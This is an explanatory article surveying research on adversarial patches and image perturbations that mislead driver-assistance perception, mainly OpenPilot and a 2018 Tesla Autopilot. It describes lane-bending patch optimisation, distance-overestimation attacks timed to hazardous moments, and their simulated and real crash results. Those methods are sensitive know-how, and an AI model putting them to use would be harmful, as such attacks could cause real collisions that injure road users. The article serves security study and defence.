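# Adversarial attacks on driver-assistance perception and the hazards of interacting functions

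## How driver-assistance functions share sensors and controls

Driver-assistance systems steer a car, keep its distance from the traffic ahead and brake in an emergency, while a person stays responsible for the driving. Most of them rely on cameras. A neural network, a program trained on many examples, uses each camera image to estimate where the lane runs, how far away the next vehicle is and how fast the gap is closing. The rest of the system acts on those estimates. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a road surface, the back of a vehicle or the image data to make an estimate wrong in a chosen direction. Several functions often use the same camera and network, so one false estimate can disrupt more than one of them at once, including the emergency braking meant to compensate for the other functions' errors.

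Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) places current commercial systems at Level 2, where the car controls both steering and speed but the driver must supervise at all times. A Level 2 car can appear more capable than its grade suggests. A new Mercedes Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph on certain highways, but they still have to keep watch (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*). Drivers using Tesla's FSD (Supervised) must also keep watch, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

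So the driver is part of the safety design, and researchers take the driver into account when they evaluate attacks. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) count an attack on steering as a success only if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, the figure they use for an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. At 50 mph, a car travels about 56 metres in that time.

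### What each function does

Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane. Both run for as long as the driver leaves them on. Automatic emergency braking brakes without the driver, but only when it predicts an imminent collision. Forward collision warning alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely, usually before emergency braking begins, and lane departure warning alerts the driver that the car is crossing a lane line.

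The table shows how driver-assistance functions usually share sensors and controls, based on work by Sato and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, 2025).

| Function | Input | Output | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centering | Front camera | Steering angle | Steering |
| Adaptive cruise control | Camera, or camera and radar; the car's own speed; the driver's set speed | Acceleration or deceleration | Engine or motor, and brakes |
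| Automatic emergency braking | Usually camera and radar | Braking command | Brakes |
| Forward collision warning | Usually the same as emergency braking | Alert | None; the driver has to act |
| Lane departure warning | Front camera | Alert | None; the driver has to act |

### One camera frame, from image to wheels

OpenPilot is an open-source Level 2 system from the American company comma.ai. Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle* reports that OpenPilot's driving model makes a new calculation roughly every 50 milliseconds. A car at 45 mph travels about a metre in that time.

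Sato and colleagues describe how a typical lane-centering system processes a camera frame. The software first crops the image to the stretch of road that contains the lane lines. A network marks points along the lines, and the software fits curves through them. Many of these networks also use information from earlier frames, which steadies the result because lane lines change little from one frame to the next. The control software then plots a path midway between the left and right lines and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Some systems do this with a PID controller, which corrects according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Others use model predictive control, which simulates how the car would move over a short period under different commands and selects the best one.

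The last step is actuation, which the car's design limits. In the vehicles that Sato and colleagues considered, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, with five such steps between camera frames. Even if a single deceived frame led the system to request a 90° turn, the steering would move by only 1.25° before the next frame arrived, and the car would drift by at most 0.3 millimetres. One bad frame is therefore harmless. A false lane does damage only if it persists over many frames, each captured after the car has begun to turn.

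Speed control uses the same frame. Zhou and colleagues describe a detection step that estimates the distance to the lead vehicle and the difference in speed. If the car also has radar, software usually merges the two sets of measurements with a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by how reliable it is. A planner then generates several possible speed profiles for the next few seconds. The system selects the one with the lowest speed and risk, and a PID controller converts it into an amount of throttle or brake.

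Commands then travel over the car's CAN network, the shared wiring on which its control units exchange messages. OpenPilot's interface device checks every command against fixed limits before passing it on. Chen and colleagues give the limits for speed control as 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. At that braking rate a car doing 50 mph needs about 71 metres to stop, so a real emergency stop has to come from something other than OpenPilot. The check also covers only the size of a command, so it would allow gentle acceleration towards a stationary truck.

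Once the car has moved, the next frame shows a slightly different road, and the whole sequence starts again from there.

### Time to collision and headway time

Two quantities describe how close the car is to trouble. Time to collision is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. Headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. (Traffic engineers often measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the vehicle in front.)

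One of the scenarios that Chen and colleagues simulate makes a convenient example. A car at 50 mph, or 22.4 m/s, comes up behind a lead vehicle at 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. The gap is 60 metres and closes at 8.9 m/s:

- Time to collision: 60 ÷ 8.9 ≈ 6.7 seconds
- Headway time: 60 ÷ 22.4 ≈ 2.7 seconds

If the lead vehicle sped up to 50 mph at that moment, the gap would stop shrinking and the time to collision would be undefined, but the headway time would still be 2.7 seconds. Headway measures how much room the driver has if something goes wrong, while time to collision measures how soon the cars will meet if they keep their current speeds. The emergency braking and collision warning functions that Chen and colleagues built both use time to collision.

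Distance is the numerator in both fractions, so an error in it changes both results by the same proportion. If the network had estimated the distance to that lead vehicle as 75 metres instead of 60, the calculated time to collision would have been 8.4 seconds, and any warning or braking that depended on it would have come late.

Readers can also use headway to judge what an experiment covers. Sato and colleagues designed their attack for free-flowing traffic, with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear headway. At 50 mph, that is 110 to 200 metres of empty road, so adaptive cruise control has no vehicle to follow.

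### Where the functions meet

In the version of OpenPilot that Zhou and colleagues describe, a single network called Supercombo processes the image and outputs 6,472 numbers, including the lane lines, the lead vehicles and the car's own motion. Steering and speed control both use these outputs. The warnings may use them too, since the same software performs adaptive cruise control, lane centering, forward collision warning and lane departure warning, according to comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation*. If cruise control accelerates because the lead vehicle appears to be far away, the same incorrect distance would not trigger a collision warning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several functions fail at once because they depend on the same faulty input or part.

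Tesla has taken this further. One end-to-end network drives the car and now also generates the picture of the surroundings on the centre screen, so a driver who glances at the screen to check the system sees output from that same network.

Carmakers differ most in how they handle emergency braking. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In some cars, switching on the assistance system turns emergency braking off. In others, emergency braking stays on but uses the same network outputs as the other functions, so anything that causes an error in cruise control also affects emergency braking. In a third group, emergency braking has a separate sensor and can still detect an obstacle when the main camera's estimate is wrong. A list of a car's sensors isn't enough to determine which arrangement it has. The Mercedes that Bierenkoven rode in has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic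 sensors, all feeding one computer. Identifying its arrangement would require knowing which sensors the emergency brake relies on and at what point the software merges their data.

Systems from two manufacturers can also share control of one car. On some models OpenPilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only keeps the car centred in its lane and leaves following and braking to the factory system, according to 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese news report on comma.ai. On models where OpenPilot only steers, a false estimate from its network would affect the steering but not directly affect the cruise control.

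Driver-assistance functions also share actuators. Adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and the driver may all send different commands to the same brakes, and an arbitration rule determines which command the brakes follow. "Function interaction" means that functions that each work as designed can together produce a hazard that none would produce alone.

### What makes it an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sensor's input designed to cause a particular error in the perception model. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one area, such as a printed surface on a road or a vehicle.

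To train a network, developers calculate how its output shifts when they slightly change each of its internal numbers. An attacker with a copy of the network can do the same calculation on an image's pixels to choose small changes in brightness that would increase the estimated distance, then apply them and repeat the process thousands of times. The aim is to find a change δ, within whatever limits the attacker has to respect, that brings the network's output for the altered image x + δ as close as possible to the wrong answer the attacker wants. The result often looks meaningless to people. Chen and colleagues note that only some patches cause a misprediction that leads to unsafe driving.

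A random fault, such as a failing sensor or a corrupted value, is not aimed in this way, so it may push the estimate in a harmless direction or occur when the road is empty. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks timed to the driving situation caused 28.6 times as many hazards as random ones. They were evaluating an attack they had designed, but it is hardly surprising that the timed attacks caused more hazards.

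Bad weather degrades the view for both the driver-assistance system and the driver, who can slow down. Unlike weather, an adversarial patch is designed to mislead the network, and it can do so even when a person can see the lane perfectly well.

A break-in to the car's software is harder to distinguish from an adversarial perturbation, because the term describes how the attacker got in rather than what the attacker changed. An intruder might send false steering commands without altering perception. Zhou and colleagues, though, alter the camera images inside the car's computer while the car is driving, so their attack is an adversarial perturbation that depends on a break-in.

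It helps to sort attacks by the point they reach:

- The scene: the road surface, or the back of another vehicle. The attacker needs no access to the car.
- The sensor: the camera lens, for instance, or the signals that a radar receives.
- The camera data: the images on their way to the network.
- The network's outputs or the control commands, further along the same chain.

Zhou and colleagues rate the physical attacker, who can affect only perception, as the weakest. The strongest attacker has compromised the software and could in principle affect a whole fleet. Further down the chain, however, a crude false command can trigger the limit checks or alarm the driver.

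Both teams assume the attacker has full knowledge of the target system, gained by studying an identical car or public code. That assumption is fair for open-source software but generous for a closed system, where success rates measured with full knowledge are a weaker guide to how often an attacker who has to guess would succeed.

### OpenPilot and why researchers use it

OpenPilot runs on a device that the owner mounts on the windscreen. Dnistran explains in *The Fisker Ocean May Finally Get Hands-Free Driving* that the current model has three cameras and sends steering, acceleration and braking commands over the car's CAN network. Zhou and colleagues call OpenPilot the only open-source production Level 2 system. Researchers can read its code, alter its network's outputs and run it in a simulator. To do the same with a carmaker's closed software, they would first have to reverse-engineer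 it. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* gives the company's own figures of more than 30,000 drivers and 402 million miles, on over 350 vehicle models.

It is still a single, unusual system, and accounts differ on whether it uses radar. Zhou and colleagues list it among the systems that combine radar with a camera, while Dnistran writes that the current device ignores the car's built-in assistance sensors. The simulator that Zhou and colleagues started from had no radar, so results from that default set-up are for a car that relies only on its camera.

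OpenPilot also has trouble without any attacker. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating five crashes in which three people died and eleven were injured. The cars may have failed to recognise or respond to stationary, slow or merging vehicles in their lane. The investigation, opened on 21 September 2026, is preliminary, and 凤凰网 cautions that a switched-on device does not prove OpenPilot was driving. But Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations without an attack, where the system sometimes braked hard only when it was already very close to the lead vehicle. Researchers who attribute a crash to a patch therefore need a comparison run without the patch.

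The OpenPilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked in 2020 steered by detected lane lines, as described above, but the current generation doesn't. The release notes *openpilot 0.11* date comma.ai's first models that ignored lane lines to 2021. A 2025 release replaced the hand-written planning step with a learned one. For version 0.11, which came out on 17 March 2026 according to *comma.ai openpilot*, the company trained the driving policy entirely inside a "world model", a large network that has learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video to predict what the cameras will show after a given steering or speed command. The policy is a small network that takes in the last two seconds of driving and outputs actions.

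Version 0.11 still predicts lane lines, road edges and lead cars, but those outputs are "only used for visualization", apart from a fallback that uses the lead-car prediction. Drivers can choose between a conventional cruise-control policy for speed and "Experimental mode", in which the end-to-end network also sets the speed. The latest release is 0.11.2, dated 23 October 2026.

All three attack studies described here predate version 0.11. In 2020, bending the detected lane lines was enough to steer the car, but now it might only distort the lines drawn on the screen. The policy still uses a neural network to process camera images, so an attacker would look for a perturbation that shifts the chosen path directly. Chen and colleagues had already simulated that kind of error on version 0.9.7 by falsifying the network's curvature output without changing the lane lines.

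## Attacks that mislead lane centering

An attacker can make a lane-centering car steer wrongly by hiding a real lane line, adding a false one or bending the lane that the network detects. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of the first two attacks on a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The researchers found that adding a line was far easier than hiding one.

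### Hidden lines and false lines on a Tesla

In that version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, one large network handled many tasks from the same camera images, including lane detection. It gave each point in the image a probability of lying on a lane line. Other software then joined the likely points into lines and discarded the doubtful ones. The lab had to treat the network as a black box because the researchers could observe its outputs but could not calculate with its internal numbers. They therefore repeatedly altered the image around a lane line, checked the output and kept the changes that helped the attack.

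The researchers found it hard to hide a lane line from the network. Heavy digital noise on the left line removed it from the output, but with weaker noise the network detected the line almost as before. On a real road, they made the left line vanish from the car's display, but the changes were so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. They suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones.

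Adding a line took much less, since three tiny squares in a camera image were enough for the software to report a lane with high confidence. The lab then put small markings on the road in an intersection and drove across with automatic steering on. The software treated the markings as a continuation of the line on the car's right. On the far side of the intersection, it mistook the real left line for the right one, and the car headed into the oncoming lane.

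The intersection helped the attack because it had no painted lines, whereas on a marked road a false line has to compete with real paint on both sides of the car in every frame. Training on worn and broken lines probably made the car more vulnerable, since a network that has learned to complete a faded line from a few fragments may also complete one that was never there. The lab also found that the car relied on the camera's lane detection alone. The car could have rejected the false line if it had known that the line led into the oncoming lane.

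The lab's report shows that the failure can happen but not how often, because it gives no count of trials. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), a peer-reviewed follow-up, Jing, Tang and colleagues again used unobtrusive markings to create a false lane and mislead a Model S. Sato and Chen, in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, object to the location because carmakers generally do not design lane centering for intersections without lane lines.

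In a 2021 USENIX Security study, Sato and colleagues chose the harder setting of roads with intact lane lines. Their attack, the Dirty Road Patch, is an adversarial patch on the road surface that resembles a dirty repair and leaves the real lane lines visible.

### How far the car has to drift

Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful when the car's edge reaches the lane line before an average driver could react. For a car in the middle of its lane, the distance to the line is (L − C) ÷ 2, where L is the width of the lane and C the width of the car. They used standard US lane widths and a Toyota RAV4, which measures about 2.13 metres with its mirrors:

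- Highway: (3.6 − 2.13) ÷ 2 = 0.735 metres
- Local road: (2.7 − 2.13) ÷ 2 = 0.285 metres

The danger starts at these thresholds. Two such cars centred side by side in neighbouring highway lanes have 1.47 metres between them, so a drift of 0.735 metres uses up half the gap. On a local road the threshold is only 0.285 metres, and ordinary drivers stray that far without an attack.

The time limit of 2.5 seconds comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least another 0.75 to act. Other guidelines that Sato and colleagues consulted use 3 seconds, and they chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating the attack's success. The handbook's figure is for braking, but they apply it to steering because a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake pedal. This analogy seems reasonable,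 but they did not measure whether it holds.

### Predicting what a turning car will see

One false frame turns the steering by at most 1.25° and moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres, but the effects of consecutive frames add up. Eighteen false frames in a row last 0.9 seconds and allow up to 22.5° of steering. The sideways drift grows much faster than the steering angle because steering gradually changes the car's heading, which in turn changes its position in the lane. If the steering angle rises steadily, the drift grows roughly with the cube of time, so doubling the number of false frames produces about eight times the drift.

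The attacker therefore has to predict how the camera's view will change as the car moves. Once the patch has pulled the car to the left, the next frame shows both the road and the patch from further left and at a slightly different angle. A pattern designed only for the middle of the lane could stop working as soon as the car starts to drift.

Optimising a patch takes thousands of rounds, far too many to drive a real car or run a full simulator each time. Sato and colleagues instead start from a single recording of the road without a patch, and calculate how each frame would have looked from the attacked car:

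1. Convert the recorded frame into a view from above and insert the current version of the patch.
2. Shift and rotate this view by the difference between the attacked car's position and the recorded car's position.
3. Convert the result back to the camera's perspective, crop it to the stretch of road that the network uses, and run the lane-centering software to obtain a steering command.
4. Calculate where that command would take the car, and use the new position for the next frame.

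The last step uses a motion model, a set of equations for how a car moves, written as Sₜ₊₁ = MM(Sₜ, τₜ). Sₜ is the car's position, heading and speed at frame t, τₜ is the steering command, and MM is the motion model, in this case the kinematic bicycle model. It treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, and needs little more than the wheelbase and the steering ratio. The shifted images have blank areas at the edges, where the recording has no data, but the crop taken from the middle is complete.

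### Bending the lane

The attacker also needs a quantity to optimise. Optimising the steering angle, the obvious choice, would require calculating how the angle responds to a small change in each pixel, but the control software contains steps that have no usable derivative. Model predictive control, for example, computes its command by solving a separate optimisation problem.

Sato and colleagues therefore work one step earlier, on the path that the controller tries to follow. If the path bends to the left, the controller will steer left. Their "lane-bending" objective adds up the slope of the path over all points and all frames:

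f = Σₜ [ Σ_d ∇ρₜ(d; X₁, …, Xₜ, θ) + λ‖Ωₜ(Xₜ)‖ₚ ]

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the path at distance d ahead of the car, as calculated at frame t, and ∇ρₜ(d) is its slope. X₁ to Xₜ are the camera images up to that frame, and the earlier ones are included because the network carries information from one frame to the next. θ is the network's parameters. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large changes to the road's appearance. Reversing the sign of the slope term turns an attack to the left into one to the right.

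Unlike the steering angle, the slope of the path can be differentiated with respect to the image pixels, because every step from pixel to slope is a differentiable formula. OpenPilot fits a cubic curve through the points that the network marks along each line, so the path has the form ρ(d) = a + bd + cd² + ed³, and its slope is b + 2cd + 3ed². For the attack, the researchers use ordinary least squares to fit the left and right lines to the marked points, then average the two lines' coefficients to get those of the path.

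In each round they calculate, for every frame, how the patch would have to change to bend the path further. They then average these changes over the whole drive, giving more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image, and update the patch. Without this weighting, the earliest frames, where the whole patch is in view but far away and small, would dominate the average.

### Results on recorded drives

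The main test attacked the lane detector of OpenPilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. It used 40 ten-second clips from *comma2k19*, a public collection of human driving in California recorded with OpenPilot's device. Half the clips came from highways and half from local roads, all with clear road ahead. Attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right made 80 scenarios.

With the heaviest penalty on visible changes, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios, or 78 of the 80, after 0.903 seconds on average. With lighter penalties it succeeded in all 80, in just under 0.89 seconds. An attentive driver who reacted at the very moment the car began to drift would, on these figures, be more than a second and a half too late. (Whether drivers would have taken over on seeing the patch is a separate question, which the researchers put to 100 people in a survey.)

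The researchers examined what made the attack succeed by comparing it with two simpler ones. The first kept the lane-bending objective but dropped the motion model, optimising the patch for random views of a single frame. The second was a straight white line, a stronger version of the Tencent markings. With the largest patch area, the full method succeeded in every scenario, the single-frame patch in 50% and the drawn line in about 54%. With the smallest area, the figures were 66%, 0% and 2.5%. The Tencent markings had covered an even shorter stretch, so a few false marks that could redirect a Tesla in an unmarked intersection would hardly have affected OpenPilot on a marked road.

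The main result is somewhat circular, because Sato and colleagues used the same motion model to design the patches and to judge whether they worked. To test how much the result depended on the model, they added random errors to the car's movement. The attack still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the car was on average a metre away from the predicted path. It also succeeded at least 88% of the time from starting positions across almost the full width of the lane.

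They also attacked two older OpenPilot networks with different designs, using a patch made for each, and succeeded in 90% of scenarios on version 0.6.6 and 100% on version 0.5.9. Patches made for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average. That figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do without a copy of the target's exact software, though all three networks came from one company and another company's design might differ more.

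### From paper road to simulated crash

These results all came from computed images. To test whether a printed patch would have the same effect, the team built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed a real OpenPilot camera at it. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° the researchers had predicted. Without it, the angle was 0.9° to the right. Under twelve lighting conditions, the patch produced angles between 20° and 24.5° to the left. The brightest condition, 1,210 lux, corresponded to midday on an overcast day, and direct sunlight is about a hundred times brighter. The camera also stood still, so the experiment tested only whether a printed patch changes the steering output, not what follows once a car is moving.

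To test a moving car, the team connected OpenPilot 0.6.6 to the driving simulator LGSVL. LGSVL has its own physics engine, so it also provided a check independent of the motion model. The team tried 18 starting positions in each of two scenes.

| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 45 mph |
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Obstacle | Concrete barrier to the left | Oncoming truck |
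| Runs ending in a collision | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to success | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |
| Average maximum drift | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |

Without the patch, the car strayed by no more than 0.018 metres on average, so OpenPilot's ordinary errors did not cause the crashes. In each run the car first moved towards the middle of the lane, correcting its starting position, and then swerved as the patch took effect.

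The 100% result came from a simulation whose patch was about twice as long as the longest one in the main test. OpenPilot controlled only the steering, and a simple separate controller held the speed constant, so the simulated car could not brake. The researchers included factory emergency braking in a test with a Toyota Camry, which used trace injection instead of a patch on the road. They never drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, citing safety and lack of access to a private test track.

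### Four families of lane detector

OpenPilot's lane detector was one design among several. Sato and Chen compared four research models, each from a different family:

- SCNN, a segmentation model, decides for every pixel whether it lies on a lane line. The Tesla network that Tencent studied also worked this way.
- UltraFast, a row-wise model, looks for at most one point per lane line in each row of the image, which saves a great deal of computation.
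- PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting model, outputs the parameters of a curve for each line. Sato and Chen put OpenPilot in this family.
- LaneATT, an anchor-based model, starts from straight candidate lines and estimates how far the real line deviates from them.

They connected each model to the steering control of OpenPilot 0.7.0 and ran 40 highway scenarios. The three attacks were the road patch made with full knowledge of the model, the same kind of patch made by observing only the model's outputs, and a drawn white line, also made from outputs alone. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car drifted at least 0.735 metres in the attacker's intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The "no attack" column gives the share in which the car strayed that far from the human driver's path without an attack. Accuracy is measured on TuSimple, a standard lane-detection benchmark.

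| Model | Accuracy | No attack | Patch, full knowledge | Patch, outputs only | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 95.6% | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 96.5% | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 95.9% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 88.6% | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

The crudest attack, a drawn line, was the most effective against LaneATT and UltraFast. Both designs are built on the assumption that lane lines are fairly straight and run in the direction of travel, and a drawn line fits that assumption. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT's structure may be a cause, and that UltraFast may rely too much on local detail. A segmentation model such as SCNN might use more of the surrounding scene, where a line that isn't parallel to the others looks out of place.

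They also see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because PolyLaneNet was the least accurate model and the hardest to fool. Four models are weak evidence for that, and among the other three, the most accurate was the least affected by the drawn line. PolyLaneNet may owe part of its robustness to a bias towards straight lines, which earlier work had noted in curve-fitting models. A detector with this bias would be hard to trick into detecting a false curve, but it would presumably also do worse on real bends.

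The "no attack" column complicates the whole comparison, because a lane-centering system that strays from the human driver's path by 0.735 metres in 30% of ordinary clips isn't fit for the road. Some of those failures reflect errors in the motion model, or human drivers who were not in the middle of the lane. The models were also trained on one dataset and tested on another. The "no attack" figures can't simply be subtracted from the others, because Sato and Chen measured drift under attack relative to a run without an attack, but measured drift without an attack relative to the human driver's path.

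A lane detector's family also doesn't determine how vulnerable a product is. OpenPilot 0.7.0 and PolyLaneNet both fit curves, yet the road patch defeated OpenPilot almost every time and PolyLaneNet in about half the scenarios. The two studies used different objectives and a different mix of roads, which may explain part of the gap. A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack's search stopped too early. Counting drift in either direction, white lines optimised against PolyLaneNet itself succeeded 48% of the time, while lines optimised against LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet 90% of the time. PolyLaneNet was evidently vulnerable to such lines, but the search against it had failed to find them.

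### Patches on the vehicle ahead

A road patch stays in one place, so the car soon passes it. At the same 2022 workshop, Cao, Guo and colleagues presented *Demo*, which put the patch on the back of a van driving in front of the victim car. In the CARLA simulator, OpenPilot 0.8.6 then planned a path into the next lane, and the car left its own lane.

A pattern on a vehicle can influence the predicted path without touching the lane lines. The network processes the whole cropped image together, and each output can depend on a wide area of it, known as the receptive field. During training, the network also learns to use vehicles ahead as evidence of where the road goes, especially where paint is faint or hidden. Cao and colleagues optimised their patch over many distances and perspectives so that it would keep working as the gap between the vehicles changed.

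Their paper is a two-page demonstration with videos. It mentions high success rates but gives no figures, and it assumes full knowledge of OpenPilot. Sato and colleagues had designed the road patch for an empty road ahead, a restriction this attack removes. Adaptive cruise control can follow the van in front, which may keep the victim behind the patch.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) extends the idea with a leading vehicle that changes the patch it displays. The attackers prepare a set of patches in advance, each for a different amount of steering. During the drive, software on the leading vehicle tracks the victim's movement and selects the patch that should correct its course. The attacker can therefore correct errors as they appear, much as lane centering does, whereas Sato and colleagues had to predict the victim's whole path before the attack began and could not correct errors in that prediction.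 The attack also has a different aim, which is to lead the victim somewhere rather than make it crash at once.

### Newer software and other systems

The Dirty Road Patch results concern software from 2019 and earlier. Research on later versions has mostly used other kinds of disturbance.

*LanEvil* (2024) is a benchmark for misleading road conditions that occur without an attacker. Its experiments ran OpenPilot in CARLA with a speed limit of 45 mph and applied the local-road criterion of 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. Road damage met that criterion in 92.31% of frames, and tyre marks led to collisions with a wall. Even so, much of the road patch's effect seems to have come from its careful design, because the single-frame patches had the same dirty appearance and failed in half the scenarios or more. The 92.31% is a share of frames, whereas Sato and colleagues counted drives, so the two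 rates are not comparable.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) examines another disturbance, physical shadows, as a means of attacking lane detectors.

Chen and colleagues falsified the curvature output of OpenPilot 0.9.7, using error sizes from earlier patch studies. Their experiments can show what such errors would do to a newer OpenPilot, but rest on the assumption that a patch could still cause them.

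End-to-end systems, in which a network goes directly from camera images to a path or control commands, have no separate lane-line output to distort, but they are vulnerable in other ways. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks research planners that generate several possible paths and score them to choose one. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, a single physical-style patch designed to work across many scenes raised the share of unsafe time-to-collision results for a planner called DiffusionDrive from 4.9% to 22.8%. The planner's other driving scores did not deteriorate in the same way. This effect is much weaker than the near-certain success against OpenPilot in 2020, but the patch had to work in scenes it was not tailored to, and the measure was different.

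An attack that produces a bad plan on a recorded drive also may not make the vehicle drive badly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. Closed-loop tests would show whether the same holds for end-to-end systems. *AD²* (2026), which reports such tests on research driving agents, says the subject has received very limited investigation.

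The physical lane experiments on commercial cars are still those done on the Tesla Model S, running software that Tesla has since replaced. No published study appears to have tested a road patch on the driving policy of OpenPilot 0.11, or repeated the Dirty Road Patch on a carmaker's own system.

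## Attacks that falsify distances and obstacles

Cruise control and emergency braking both depend on an estimate of what is ahead and how far away it is. An attack can make the system overestimate the distance to a vehicle, miss an object, or detect one that isn't there. An overestimated distance or a missed object delays or prevents braking. A false detection makes the car brake unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the traffic behind.

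### Stretching the distance to the lead vehicle

Many attacks on neural networks try to change how the network classifies an object, so that it no longer labels a car as a car. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does not reliably defeat adaptive cruise control. The planner works with the distance to the lead vehicle and the difference in speed, and neither number has to change when the network becomes less sure of what it sees. (If the network lost the lead vehicle completely, the car would presumably speed up to its set speed, but lowering a detection score doesn't guarantee that.)

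Their attack therefore targets the distance estimate itself. In each camera frame, it looks for small changes to the image of the lead vehicle that minimise

Σ_d −∇g(d, θ) + λ‖Δₜ‖ₚ

Here g is a smooth curve fitted to the network's predicted distances, ∇g is its slope and Δₜ is the perturbation at frame t. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression increases the slope. As in the lane-bending objective of Sato and colleagues, θ is the network's parameters and the λ term limits visible changes.

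As a car catches up with another, the distance between them falls, so its slope over time is negative. Raising the slope makes the estimated distance fall more slowly than the real one, and the error grows without a sudden jump. A slowly shrinking distance also suggests a low closing speed, so the planner may receive a distance that is too long and a closing speed that is too low.

A car travelling at 60 mph gains 11.2 metres every second on a lead vehicle travelling at 35 mph. If the network overestimates the distance between them by 15 metres, any response based on time to collision comes about 1.3 seconds late, even if the network estimates the closing speed correctly.

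The attack also starts only when acceleration would be hazardous. Zhou and colleagues define this as when the headway time is below a safe limit, for instance two to three seconds, and the car is travelling faster than the lead vehicle.

### Simulated collisions

Zhou and colleagues ran OpenPilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator, with the car travelling at 60 mph and starting 75 metres behind the lead vehicle. The lead vehicle held steady at 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. The first experiments had no emergency braking and no simulated driver. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

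| Changes to the image | Timing | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen by driving situation | 0.7% |
| Optimised by the full method | Random | 3.5% |
| Optimised by Auto-PGD, an existing method | Chosen by driving situation | 53.4% |
| Optimised by the full method | Chosen by driving situation | 100% |

Random changes caused only seven collisions in 1,000 runs, even when they were well timed. Ordinary image noise is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a designed perturbation. Auto-PGD had time for only five rounds of optimisation per frame. The full method carried its result over from one frame to the next, so it didn't have to start again every 50 milliseconds.

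In all four scenarios, the car was initially closing on slower traffic, which favors this attack. The 100% figure shows that OpenPilot's speed control did not correct the error by itself, but it isn't a crash rate for supervised driving. The attack succeeded less often once the researchers added a simulated driver and emergency braking.

### Errors on a real Lexus

Zhou and colleagues also measured the distance error on a 2020 Lexus NX fitted with comma.ai's device. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, it added an average of 15.3 metres.

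During the road test, the researchers ran two copies of the network at once. One received the original images, while the other received the altered images and only recorded its estimates. The 15.3-metre perception error measured in traffic therefore doesn't show how the car would have reacted. In the simulations, errors of more than 10 metres had led to sudden acceleration and a collision.

The attack causes larger errors at short distances, where there is the least time to recover from them. In 200 videos from the comma2k19 collection, it added an average of 18.65 metres when the lead vehicle was less than 20 metres away, but only 3.73 metres when it was more than 80 metres away. The average over all distances was 4.91 metres because most frames showed distant vehicles. A nearby vehicle fills more of the image, which probably gives the attack more pixels to alter.

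To test the whole system, the team drove the Lexus at a cruise speed of 28 mph towards a full-size mock car that remote-controlled robots moved along the road. Without the attack, the Lexus slowed to about 5 mph and followed the mock car at a safe distance. With the attack, it hit the mock car even though emergency braking was active. The experiment shows that the error can affect a real car's motion, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

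### Access to the car's computer, or a patch on a truck

To alter camera data inside a moving car, an attacker must break into its software or internal network, which is a much stronger assumption than a printed patch requires. With that access, the attacker can adjust the attack for every frame, whereas a printed pattern has to work as the distance, angle and light change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a screen or projector could deliver a similar attack from outside, but they did not test this, so their success rates may not apply to it.

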